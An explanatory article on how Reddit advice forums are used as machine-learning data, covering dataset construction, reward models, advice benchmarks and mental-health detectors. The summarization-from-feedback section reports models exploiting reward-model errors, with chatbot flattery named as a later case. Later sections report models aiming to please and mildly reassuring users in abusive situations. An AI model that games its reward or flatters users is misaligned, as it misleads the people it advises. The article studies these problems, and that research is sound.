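# Online advice forums as data for machine learning: uses, limits and ethics

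## What is an advice forum, and why does machine learning use it?

An advice forum is an online community where people describe a personal problem, usually under a pseudonym, and strangers answer in public. The problem may be a jealous partner, a landlord who keeps the deposit, a lump under the skin or suicidal thoughts. A few of these forums, such as AskMetafilter, are independent, but the largest group is on Reddit, an American discussion site, and most of the research uses that group. Reddit is made up of themed communities called subreddits, written r/name, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In March 2026 Reddit counted 127 million visitors a day, more than 100,000 active communities and over 25 billion posts and comments.

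Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. It needs many examples, and for many purposes each one must come with an answer, such as whether a message is spam or which of two translations is better. Paying people to supply these answers is slow and expensive. Users of an advice forum supply them for free in the course of arguing with one another.

### One thread, from question to verdict

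Suppose a woman shares a flat with a friend whose boyfriend has slept there five nights a week for two months. She tells him to pay a third of the electricity bill or go home, and her friend is furious. The woman describes the quarrel on r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where strangers decide who was in the wrong. She posts from a new account, which Reddit users call a throwaway, so that nobody who knows her will recognise it. Her post is about 400 words long, which is typical according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025), a study based on archived posts from forty subreddits and interviews with moderators and heavy users.

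Commenters reply with a code and then their reasons. NTA means "not the asshole", YTA "you are the asshole", ESH "everyone sucks here" and NAH "no asshole here", while INFO is a request for more information. One commenter writes NTA because three people use the hot water and two pay for it. Another writes ESH and thinks the woman should have spoken to her friend in the first week, before confronting the boyfriend. A third asks about the lease's rules on guests. The woman then adds that she had raised the matter twice.

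Anyone with a Reddit account can vote a post or comment up or down. Its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, and influences how prominently Reddit shows it. A comment that gets upvotes early moves up the page, where more people see it and vote on it, so score is a doubtful measure of quality.

Moderators remove posts that break the rules and ban people who keep breaking them. They rely heavily on software, especially Automod, which removes or approves posts by rules the moderators write. Reddit replaced parts of Automod with AI enforcement in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*. Between November 2022 and April 2023, the bot that runs r/AmItheAsshole recorded 45,597 judgments and 445,160 moderation actions, nearly ten removals, bans or other interventions for every post that received a judgment.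 A dataset of finished threads therefore contains only what was left after moderation.

After eighteen hours the bot tallies the comments and attaches a verdict to the post as a flair, Reddit's word for a short tag beside a title or username. The woman with the electricity bill gets NTA. In those five months, 72% of the verdicts were NTA and 16% were YTA.

A copy of her thread now contains a real problem in the asker's own words, about a hundred human answers (some contradicting each other), a ranking of those answers, and a verdict. It also contains a username, which a researcher can use to find the account's other posts. Most subreddits have no verdicts, but their flairs often name a topic, and the subreddit's name is itself a category, so posts on r/SuicideWatch are already separated from posts on r/AskReddit.

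Reagle notes that most askers abandon or delete their accounts, and few report what happened next. Volunteers on r/BestofRedditorUpdates find the exceptions and compile about ten a day. A high score therefore shows that readers liked the advice, but almost never that it worked.

### The main communities

A subreddit's size is harder to state than it used to be, because in September 2025 Reddit replaced the member count on each subreddit's page with the number of weekly visitors. Tubefilter (2025) reported that the company thought membership often reflected a subreddit's age rather than its current activity.

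A subreddit's membership can be a poor guide to how many people visit it. r/relationship_advice had between 12 and 14 million members in 2024, by Reagle's figures. r/AmItheAsshole was the most-viewed community on Reddit in 2022 and had 24.5 million members in August 2026. Yet neither appears in a November 2025 list of the twenty most visited non-adult subreddits, which Reddit's leadership gave in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*. r/AskReddit, a forum for general questions, came first with 15.5 million weekly visitors. r/AmIOverreacting, where people ask whether they have made too much of something, had 6.5 million.

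The posts a researcher finds in each forum depend largely on its moderators. The moderators of r/AmItheAsshole forbid stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, and they insist that theirs is not an advice forum because commenters are there to assign blame. Researchers who want opinions on adultery would more naturally turn to r/relationship_advice, though its moderators don't allow posts that involve people under eighteen. r/Advice, which had about a million members in 2024, allows almost any subject, but most of its posts are about interpersonal matters.

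The moderators of r/legaladvice, which had 2.6 million members in 2024, deliberately do not check who is a lawyer. One of them, a lawyer who posts as u/Zanctmao, told Reagle that they did not want young attorneys looking for clients there, or users believing they had obtained legal counsel. They do award a "Quality Contributor" flair, but police officers and social workers can hold it as well as lawyers. They also lock threads early because they think a good answer usually comes within twelve hours. The moderators of r/AskDocs, by contrast, verify medical credentials and give a flair to those who pass. A dataset builder can therefore sort the answers on r/AskDocs by the answerer's profession, which is much harder on r/legaladvice.

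r/SuicideWatch is a support forum for people who are thinking of suicide. *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts*, a 2021 study, counted 90,518 posts there by 42,723 authors, at least half of whom had posted only once. The rhythm of the place is its own. Khassenova (2025), in *Analyzing Posting Trends on r/Suicidewatch Compared to Popular Subreddits*, found that activity peaks on Mondays and Tuesdays and that its proportional growth has been more durable than r/AskReddit's.

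### How the genre came to Reddit

People have asked strangers for advice in print since about 1690, when John Dunton started the *Athenian Mercury*. In later newspaper columns, a columnist such as Ann Landers chose a few letters and had space for only a brief answer to each. Some papers let readers respond to one another, as the *Boston Globe* did from 1884, but in very few words. On Reddit, many users reply and vote in place of a columnist, a change that *The advice genre* treats as the main break with print.

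Nobody planned Reddit's advice forums. Reddit opened in June 2005 as a site for sharing links, and in 2008 users still needed a trick to publish a text-only post, according to *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*. On 22 January 2008 Steve Huffman, one of the founders, announced that users could create their own subreddits. r/AskReddit appeared the same month and soon filled up with questions about love, many of them drawn by u/Saydrah, whose replies had won a following. Other users complained. In June 2009 Ryan Lester, who was still in high school, opened r/relationship_advice to give people with such questions somewhere else to go, and made u/Saydrah a moderator. r/Advice followed in July, under the title "Your Home PC Helpdesk", and r/legaladvice in October. r/AskReddit has since banned requests for personal advice.

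r/AskDocs dates from 2013. Its founder welcomed the first verified doctor within a day and announced two days later that the doctor was a fake.

The same year, Marc Beaulac, a photographer, fell out with a colleague over the office air conditioning. r/AskReddit's moderators kept rejecting his question about it, so he started r/AmItheAsshole and asked it there. An older subreddit, r/amiwrong, already served the same purpose, but Beaulac's soon grew much larger. He attributes its growth to the name, his own promotion of it in popular threads, and a game based on the voting. Whoever writes the highest-voted top-level comment in a thread earns a point, and points earn joke ranks from "Partassipant" (1 point) up to "Galasstic Overlord" (1,500). The game gives commenters a reason to write what voters will like, and this incentive affects the verdicts that researchers treat as moral judgments.

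Users unhappy with moderation kept starting offshoots, a few of which are useful to researchers. A bot fills r/AITAFiltered with threads from r/AmItheAsshole in which no more than 70% of the votes agreed, so researchers have a ready-made set of disputed cases.

### Three uses of the same thread

Some researchers use forum posts to learn about the people who write them. They train a classifier, which is a model that sorts texts or people into categories, on posts that each carry a label, such as "posted on r/SuicideWatch". A label is the answer that the model learns to predict or that researchers use to grade it. Training adjusts the model until it can guess the label from the wording, and the researchers then test it on posts it was not trained on. They can also use what the same people post in other forums. Of the r/SuicideWatch authors in the 2021 study, 8,065 had also posted on r/AskReddit,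 where a person in distress may be writing about something unrelated. This approach is limited because the label records where somebody posted, not what a clinician would find.

Others want a machine that gives the advice. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is first pretrained to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including forum threads. Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower set, such as questions from r/relationship_advice paired with their highest-scoring answers. Companies pay for this material. Google has a licence, and Columbia Journalism Review puts the value of OpenAI's agreement with Reddit at around $70 million a year. Chatbots can also look up forum answers for users without being trained on them. The analytics firm Profound found that Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site between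 August 2024 and June 2025.

Researchers can also use the community's verdicts to build a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. They can take a few thousand stories like the one about the electricity bill, remove the verdicts, ask several chatbots who was in the wrong, and count how often each one agrees with the crowd. With the verdict shares of 2022–23, a program that always answered NTA would match the crowd 72% of the time, so a sensible benchmark balances the verdicts or reports the results for each verdict separately.

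These uses depend on different parts of the thread, so an error that ruins one may not harm another. A classifier of askers can succeed even if every reply is foolish. A model that imitates the replies can tolerate many invented problems, since sound advice about a made-up quarrel is still sound advice. Using the crowd's verdict as a benchmark is riskier, because the crowd must be right, or the researcher must at least explain whose opinion the verdict represents.

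Researchers have mostly obtained the text through Reddit's API, which lets programs request posts and comments, or from archives such as Pushshift, which lost its general access in 2023. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public API access on 31 October 2026 and will close that access altogether in March 2027, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026).

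### Who is represented, what is reliable, who agreed

Whatever the use, a researcher has to ask whose problems and opinions the threads contain. Only logged-in visitors can vote or comment on Reddit, and 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026 were not logged in (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*), so the people who vote are a minority of its readers. The collection method also distorts the data. In NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, testers at a Brazilian university lab ran identical searches through the API and got different numbers of posts depending on how they sorted the results.

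A thread can come from exactly the right people and still be untrue. The asker gives one side of the story and sometimes makes it up. In *Carefully Using ‘Big-but-Intimate Data’* (2026), a talk on the ethics of quoting such posts, Reagle lists seven Redditors whose stories he excerpts at length and cites openly. He thinks one of them is probably a hoaxer. The answers are also open to doubt when nobody checks who is giving them.

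The woman with the electricity bill agreed to let strangers judge her on one forum, but not to have her post train a chatbot or become an item in a test. Many researchers reply that her post was public anyway. Reagle objects that this ignores the person behind it, who may mind even when the researcher disguises the source. Many posters want their words to disappear. Reagle (2023) reports in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* that users delete roughly half of all submissions to r/Advice, r/AmItheAsshole and r/relationship_advice, most of them within the first day and week. If the woman deletes her post on the second day, an archive that copied it on the first still has it.

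## How do forum threads teach a model to give advice?

Developers can use a forum thread to train a language model in four ways. They can include it in the large body of web text from which the model learns language. They can train the model to write the thread's best answers. They can use the votes to teach it which of two answers readers liked better. They can also take only the posts and have paid raters compare what models write about them. Developers often combine these methods.

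### Reading the forum

In pretraining, a model processes a passage one token at a time, usually a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. Nobody labels which passages are advice, but to predict the replies on r/legaladvice well, a model has to learn that commenters answer questions about a withheld deposit by discussing deadlines, letters and small claims courts.

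Developers have also used Reddit to choose text from other websites. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI wanted web pages that people had found worth reading, without paying anyone to find them. Its researchers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only those whose posts had at least three karma, Reddit's term for points from votes. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained the text of about eight million documents but not the Reddit discussions under the links. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) later used models pretrained on a mixture of WebText, books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a very large copy of the public web.

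A pretrained model mostly continues text, so a user who wants advice has to write a prompt that advice would naturally follow. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) did this in *TuringAdvice* with GPT-3, which OpenAI had not released for fine-tuning. They pasted each question into a mock Reddit page that ended where a comment with 533 points would begin. They chose the commenter's name by searching Google for "best advice giver on reddit". GPT-3 then wrote the comment, sometimes adding imitation buttons such as "Submit" and "Reply". Sometimes it wrote nothing, and they ran it again.

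### Copying the answers

In fine-tuning, the training program gives the model a question and makes one particular answer more probable. To collect examples, Zellers and colleagues took questions posted between 2009 and 2019 from ten subreddits, including r/relationships, r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They kept a comment if it scored at least 10 and at least a tenth as much as the thread's top comment, so that one question could have several good answers. This gave them 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations.

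The comments a developer keeps for training can strongly affect a model's judgments, as a website from April 2022 shows. Tech Brew (2022) reported that developer Alex Petros and artist Morry Kolman let visitors type in a story and get three judgments on it, each from a separate copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on r/AmItheAsshole. According to their notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, they began with more than 100,000 pairs of a post and a comment, and kept only those in which the comment opened with a clear code such as YTA instead of working up to it. They trained one copy on all the remaining pairs, one only on comments that blamed the poster, and one only on comments that absolved the poster. According to FlowingData (2022), the second copy always blamed the visitor and the third always absolved them.

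Petros and Kolman didn't need to falsify any comments to demonstrate bias from skewed data. Since one post can have many comments, the same story could appear in both skewed sets with opposite answers. Even the copy trained on every clear judgment was probably not impartial, because the subreddit's verdicts are mostly NTA ("not the asshole"), and a model that imitates its comments will tend to take the poster's side.

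A developer who copies whole comments also copies a lot of text that isn't advice. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice*, Govindarajan, Chen and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to highlight the advice in replies to 684 posts from r/AskParents and r/needadvice. The replies contained 18,456 sentences, and advice made up about three in ten of those on r/AskParents and nearly four in ten on r/needadvice. In the rest, commenters wished the asker luck, backed up a suggestion or thought aloud about the situation.

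Advice is hard to separate from anecdote because people often advise by telling their own story. Asked about parenting with a history of depression, one commenter wrote "I took my meds the whole time," which is advice in that thread but would be an anecdote in another. In a hand-checked sample of only 213 sentences, such stories made up 16% of the advice sentences from r/AskParents and 6% of those from r/needadvice. BERT, an early language model from Google, identified advice much better than hand-written rules did, but it performed less well on the stories. A developer who used it to filter a training set would lose some advice from experienced parents.

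### Turning votes into preferences

Training a model to imitate good answers makes no use of the bad ones. Preference training uses both, by pairing two answers to the same question and labeling the better one. Votes seem to provide these labels without extra annotation, but earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the answer with more votes may not be the better one.

Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford took the time of writing into account when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which holds 385,563 pairs of comments. They count comment A as preferred to comment B if A was written later but has the higher score, since a head start can't explain that result. If the earlier comment has the higher score, they can't infer a preference. The documentation contains an error about this rule. The introduction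 and the description of the data fields give it as above, but the list of selection criteria reverses it, with the preferred comment written "no later than" the other. Only the first version fits the reasoning, and users can check it against the timestamps that come with each pair.

The pairs come from 18 subreddits:

| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, engineering and scholarship | r/AskAcademia, r/AskAnthropology, r/AskEngineers, r/AskHistorians, r/AskPhilosophy, r/AskPhysics, r/AskScience, r/AskSocialScience | 144,248 | 37% |
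| Cooking and baking | r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking | 98,014 | 25% |
| Law, health, work, animals and cars | r/legaladvice, r/AskDocs, r/AskHR, r/AskVet, r/AskCarGuys | 47,034 | 12% |
| Other | r/changemyview, r/AskScienceFiction, r/explainlikeimfive | 96,267 | 25% |

The Stanford dataset includes no relationship forums. The team wanted questions whose answers had some objective basis and did not rest entirely on personal experience. A model that learns "helpfulness" from this dataset is trained on twice as many judgments about food as about law, health, work, animals and cars combined.

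The next step is to train a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The training rests on one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Suppose the thread about the electricity bill from the previous section has three comments. "Check what the lease says about guests" is posted at 10:00 and ends with a score of 40. "Ask for a third of the bill from next month, but talk to your friend first" is posted at 11:30 and reaches 120. "Change the locks" is posted at 13:00 and gets 15. Only one of the three possible pairs meets the Stanford rule. The bill comment is preferred to the lease comment because it was posted later and scored higher. The lease and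 bill comments both outscored the locks comment, but they were posted earlier and had more time to collect votes.

An untrained reward model might give the bill comment (A) a score of r(A) = 0.2 and the lease comment (B) a score of r(B) = 0.5. The difference is −0.3, so the model puts the probability that readers prefer A at only 0.43. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.85. Because readers preferred A, training raises r(A) and lowers r(B) slightly, in proportion to 1 minus the probability, so the pairs the model gets most wrong change it most. After training on many pairs, the scores might be 1.1 and 0.1, which give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.1 and 10.1 would give the same probability and loss.

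The trained model can score text that nobody has voted on. It might give the locks comment −1.5 and a chatbot's new answer 1.6. At that score, the model predicts that readers would prefer the chatbot's answer to the bill comment 62% of the time.

Each label records only which comment scored higher, so a result of 120 to 40 trains the model exactly as 41 to 40 would. Busy threads can also dominate the training data, since 50 comments contain up to 1,225 pairs. The Stanford team therefore suggests keeping only pairs in which the preferred comment has at least double the other's score, and no more than five pairs per post. A reward model trained on the full set picked the preferred comment in 72 to 73% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but it does poorly on subreddits unlike those it trained on. The team also warns in the documentation that the preferred answer isn't necessarily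 the more factual one.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used this data, together with the summaries described next, to compare full training with a method that uses fewer computing resources by changing only a small set of added weights. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, has more than a million examples from Reddit and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

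### Paying people to choose

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI took only the posts from Reddit and paid for the judgments. The task was to summarise a post in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit suits this because many people end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary. The team kept 123,169 of about three million such posts after removing duplicates, posts on topics such as suicide, and posts whose summaries were too short or too long.

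According to the paper's appendix, 63,324 of the training posts (54%) came from r/relationships, 13% from r/AskReddit, 7% from r/relationship_advice, and under 2% each from r/legaladvice and r/Advice. One influential early demonstration of training on human ratings therefore relied largely on posts about relationship problems, though its models learned to summarize the posts rather than give advice.

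The training had three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on the posters' own summaries. They then showed hired labelers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, which produced 64,832 comparisons, and trained a reward model on these with the formula above. Last came reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The full reward for a summary y of a post x is

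R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the model gives to y before and after this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the reward model gives a summary 2.0, but the new model is 22,000 times as likely as the old one to write it. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, and with β at 0.05, the value the team used, the penalty is 0.5 and the reward drops to 1.5.

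Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size without the feedback stage, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries and labelers liked them.

The team also found that as they weakened the penalty, labelers' opinions of the summaries first rose and then fell, while the reward model's predictions kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave high scores to summaries that people disliked. A reward model estimates human preferences from a limited number of examples, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Chatbots that learn to flatter their users are a later example of the same problem.

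### Votes as the reward, and unethical tips

Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers for thousands of hours of comparisons. *AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Reddit votes to compare answers to everyday personal questions, such as how to secretly find out a girlfriend's ring size. The dataset has 10,350 questions, with an average of 8.9 answers and 164 upvotes per thread. Most come from r/LifeProTips, where moderators allow only safe advice, and the rest come from r/UnethicalLifeProTips, where they allow only unsafe advice.

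Their reward model learns from a whole ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of each choice is e^r for the chosen answer divided by the sum of e^r over the answers still available. With two answers, this is the σ formula. For the three comments on the electricity bill, with scores of 1.1, 0.1 and −1.5, the chance of that order is 0.69 × 0.83, or about 58%.

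The model did best when trained on the top five answers. Training it on the whole thread made it worse, which Kim and colleagues blame on noisy votes for low-ranked answers. It still told the top answer from the second in only 57.5% of threads, compared with 54% for GPT-4 Turbo, which was not trained on the data, and 67% for human judges.

Kim and colleagues report that unsafe advice was "much easier to learn" than safe advice, even though it made up only 1,350 of the 9,350 threads in their training set. Fine-tuning two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on the answers made their advice more helpful but less safe. Reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on forum votes strengthened both effects. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that showed empathy, practicality and creativity and gave little weight to ethics, because voters on the unethical forum had rewarded clever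 tips regardless of harm. DPO, which trains directly on the ranked answers without a separate reward model, recovered most of the lost safety, probably because most of those answers were safe.

The harm scores need some caution because they came from a classifier trained only on labels from these same two forums, so they partly reflect which forum a piece of advice resembles. But human judges and GPT-4 both found that the trained models had become more helpful, so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have noticed nothing wrong.

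### Testing the advice on new problems

Zellers and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could help somebody with a problem it had never seen. They decided against the most natural test, posting the model's answers on Reddit and counting the votes, because the askers have real problems. Somebody might mistake a machine's answer for one that humans had endorsed and do something harmful.

They moved the judging elsewhere instead. For each round they collected 200 popular situations from the previous two weeks, which no model could have met in training, and left out posts about assault, suicide and abuse. Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw each situation with two unlabelled answers, one from a model and one the top-scoring comment on Reddit. They chose the more helpful one, and the majority decided. They then rated the loser as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous.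 A model whose advice was as good as the crowd's favourite would win half the time. These are the results for situations posted between 28 October and 7 November 2020:

| Source of the advice | Preferred to Reddit's top answer |
|---|---|
| Stock phrases chosen by topic | 2.5% |
| Top answer to the most similar old question | 4.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights, not fine-tuned) | 4.0% |
| Grover-Mega (1.5 billion, fine-tuned) | 4.5% |
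| T5 (11 billion, fine-tuned) | 14.5% |
| Reddit's second-best answer | 41% |

Fine-tuning on forum answers evidently helped, since T5 beat GPT-3, a model sixteen times its size that was given only the mock web page as a prompt. T5 was still far behind the second-ranked Reddit answers. Most of the mistakes were failures to understand the question. A manager in New Jersey explained that the job required staying on the property for the whole shift, and asked whether an employer could forbid eating indoors. T5's reply was a question about whether there was a reason for not leaving the property. The system that reused old answers returned one that said "You were blackout drunk". Workers rated 10% of GPT-3's answers dangerous, against 3% of T5's.

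The test separated people from machines easily, but it separated one machine from another less well. T5 had scored 9% in a February 2020 round with stricter worker selection, and the margins of error of the two results overlap. The judges were also bystanders who never had to follow the advice.

### Forum advice against the models of 2025 and 2026

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline. They asked 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personnel staff and therapists, to compare the two models' answers with the thread's top comment and another high-scoring one, without knowing which was which. The raters placed both models clearly above the top comment, and the gap grew when they had to imagine the asker following the advice for several months.

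Some of the threads may have been in the models' training data, so three of the researchers rated answers to 20 newer posts from November 2025. On a seven-point scale of likely effectiveness, GPT-4o averaged 5.98 and Reddit's top comment 4.73. The raters also gave GPT-4o higher scores for aiming to please more than to guide (5.03 against 3.45).

The models probably lead partly because their answers are more thorough. When a lonely, unemployed 31-year-old who was physically fit asked for advice, the top comment was a single sentence that suggested becoming a fitness instructor. GPT-4o replied with a numbered plan covering small goals, new interests, a daily routine and old friends. In a follow-up, a language model edited both kinds of answer, and new raters rated the edited human comments highest overall, ahead of the edited GPT-4o answers. The editing had lengthened the human comments from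 an average of 113 words to 317. Reddit's commenters, then, often had a good idea but did not develop it. The study covers only self-discipline, and nobody checked whether any of the advice worked.

On more painful subjects, models and forums differ in what they recommend. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with replies that Reddit communities had favoured, on 1,280 situations. Another language model sorted each reply into one of five styles. Between 91% and nearly 100% of the models' replies fell into the reassuring style, "Healer", compared with 46% of the human replies. The human replies varied between comfort, challenge and practical help depending on the forum, while the models' replies mostly did not. The comparison does not show whose advice was better.

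*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found similar behaviour in four cheaper models on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice. The models used words such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the commenters did, so they were not misreading the situation as T5 had. But on posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used language about leaving the relationship, usually over abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, the models advised leaving about half as often as the top comment did.

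The size of that gap is partly due to the study's design. Van Nuenen selected these 153 posts based on what commenters had written about leaving, so the human rate was bound to be high. Van Nuenen also does not treat the forum's advice as correct, because its voters reward certainty and assume that the asker can afford to leave and has somewhere else to go. Still, the posts include cases of abuse, where mild encouragement to communicate could do real damage.

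Ratings of advice may also be a poor measure of its effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with either a language model or another person about how much to donate. They judged the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but those who talked to it donated no more or less than those who talked to a person or to nobody.

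## How are Reddit posts turned into detectors of depression and suicide risk?

Researchers who build detectors of mental illness from Reddit collect what people with a diagnosis have written there on any subject, so that a classifier can learn how it differs from what other people write. The advice itself is of little use to them. They cannot examine thousands of pseudonymous users, so they rely on a proxy label inferred from behaviour, usually from a statement such as "I was officially diagnosed with ADHD last year."

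### The standard recipe

Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, searched Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016 for statements like "I was just diagnosed with depression". Three laypeople then read each match to exclude guesses, denials and quotations, such as a user repeating a brother's announcement. A user counted as diagnosed if at least two readers accepted the match. The resulting dataset, RSDD, has 9,210 depressed users.

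Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018), in *SMHD*, extended the method to nine conditions and replaced the readers with stricter search patterns. Their program looks for a diagnosis phrase within 40 characters of a condition's name, and drops anyone who also denies a diagnosis. The names come from the headings of the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, along with synonyms, misspellings and slang. When the team read 100 matches for each condition, an average of 95.8% were real claims of that diagnosis. Anxiety had the lowest share, at 90%, because people diagnosed with depression often add that they have an anxiety problem.

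Those checks establish only that a user claims a diagnosis. Yates and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the claim is true. People who have depression but never mention it can also be labelled healthy.

The next step is to delete posts that reveal a user's label, since a classifier could otherwise rely on the sentence the label was based on. Cohan and colleagues removed every post in a mental health subreddit and every post with a term such as "OCD", "diagnosis" or "suffering from". They dropped diagnosed users who had fewer than 50 posts left.

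The researchers then need a control group of users without the label, matched to the labelled users. In SMHD, a control must share at least one subreddit with the diagnosed user, have between half and twice as many posts, and never have used a mental health term. So few people met the last condition that the team found enough controls for only 20,406 of the 36,948 diagnosed users. Those 20,406 and their 335,952 controls make up the main dataset.

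Yates and colleagues matched more closely. They worked out what share of each user's posts went to each subreddit, and compared users by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two users' posts that are in subreddit i. Users who divide their posts among subreddits in the same proportions are at distance 0, and users with no subreddit in common are at distance 1. If a depressed user splits their posts equally between r/AskReddit and r/gaming, a control who posts only on r/AskReddit is at distance 0.54. Each depressed user was matched with the 12 nearest controls who had a similar number of posts.

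*MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to posts from January 2018 to September 2024. The posts came from the Arctic Shift archive, because researchers could no longer share the older datasets built on Pushshift. MindSET covers seven conditions and has about 13 million posts by some 50,000 diagnosed users, along with 170,611 controls. The team removed duplicates, sexually explicit posts and non-English posts. They matched controls only by number of posts, and describe no matching by subreddit.

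### What the scores mean

Precision is the share of flagged users who have the label, and recall is the share of labelled users the classifier flags, both measured on users held back for testing. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). If a classifier flags 80 users, 60 of them correctly, and 100 users have the label, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for SMHD and MindSET. FastText is a small neural network that learns from words and fragments of words, and RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT.

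| Condition | SMHD, word counts | SMHD, FastText | MindSET, word counts | MindSET, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 53 | 54 | 86 | 83 |
| ADHD | 45 | 47 | 85 | 83 |
| Anxiety | 54 | 54 | 87 | 83 |
| Bipolar disorder | 52 | 51 | 89 | 85 |
| PTSD | 57 | 58 | 89 | 86 |
| Autism | 43 | 50 | 89 | 85 |
| OCD | 42 | 45 | 85 | – |
| Schizophrenia | 40 | 45 | – | – |
| Eating disorders | 24 | 41 | – | – |

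Scores on MindSET are far higher than on SMHD, and much of the difference comes from the proportion of controls in the test. Mankarious and colleagues tested on equal numbers of diagnosed users and controls, while SMHD has at least nine controls for every diagnosed user. Their word-count model for depression had a recall of 83% and a precision of 88%, so with 1,000 users in each group it would flag 830 diagnosed users correctly and about 113 controls falsely. With 9,000 controls, the same error rate would produce about 1,020 false flags, lowering precision to 45% and F1 from about 85 to 58. The best score for depression on SMHD is 54.

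Mankarious and colleagues also report a gain of 18 points for autism over the best earlier result. Their model counts the words in everything a user wrote, while the earlier one took a single post at a time as input. When they repeated the earlier set-up on their own data, the gains were between two and seven points.

### Why word counts beat BERT

The word-count method represents each user as a list of how often they use each word, giving extra weight to words that few people use and ignoring word order. RoBERTa processes words in context, and Mankarious and colleagues had fine-tuned it for the task, but it scored two to four points lower than the word-count method when they joined each user's posts together. A similar model scored 78 to 82 when it classified single posts.

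The paper does not explain the result, but the difference in how much text each method uses probably accounts for much of it. The average depressed user in MindSET wrote about 18,000 words, and the word counts include all of them. The fine-tuned models had a stated limit of 256 tokens, which is fewer than 200 words, or about 1% of that user's writing.

Other experiments also suggest that models do better when they read more of a user's posts. On SMHD, FastText beat a more elaborate neural network on most conditions, which Cohan and colleagues attribute to FastText reading all of a user's posts. Yates and colleagues' model for RSDD reached an F1 of 0.51 on each user's earliest 400 posts and 0.65 on 1,500 random ones. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran every earlier post through MentalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training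 on mental health forums, and averaged the results. MentalBERT then matched word counts.

Detectors need hundreds of posts from each user because the differences in language are small. Depressed users in SMHD write "I", "me" and "my" more often than controls, but the two averages are less than a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Word counts may also succeed because they are very good at detecting what people like to talk about, rather than signs of depression.

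### Labels from subreddits and from raters

The easiest alternative to searching for diagnosis statements is to use the subreddit as the label. Hasan and Saquer (2026) did this for four tasks in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*. Their suicide dataset has 37,821 posts. It labels posts from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and posts from communities such as r/socialanxiety and r/geopolitics as non-suicidal. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 93% on this dataset and between 98% and 99.5% on the datasets for bipolar disorder and for mental illness in general.

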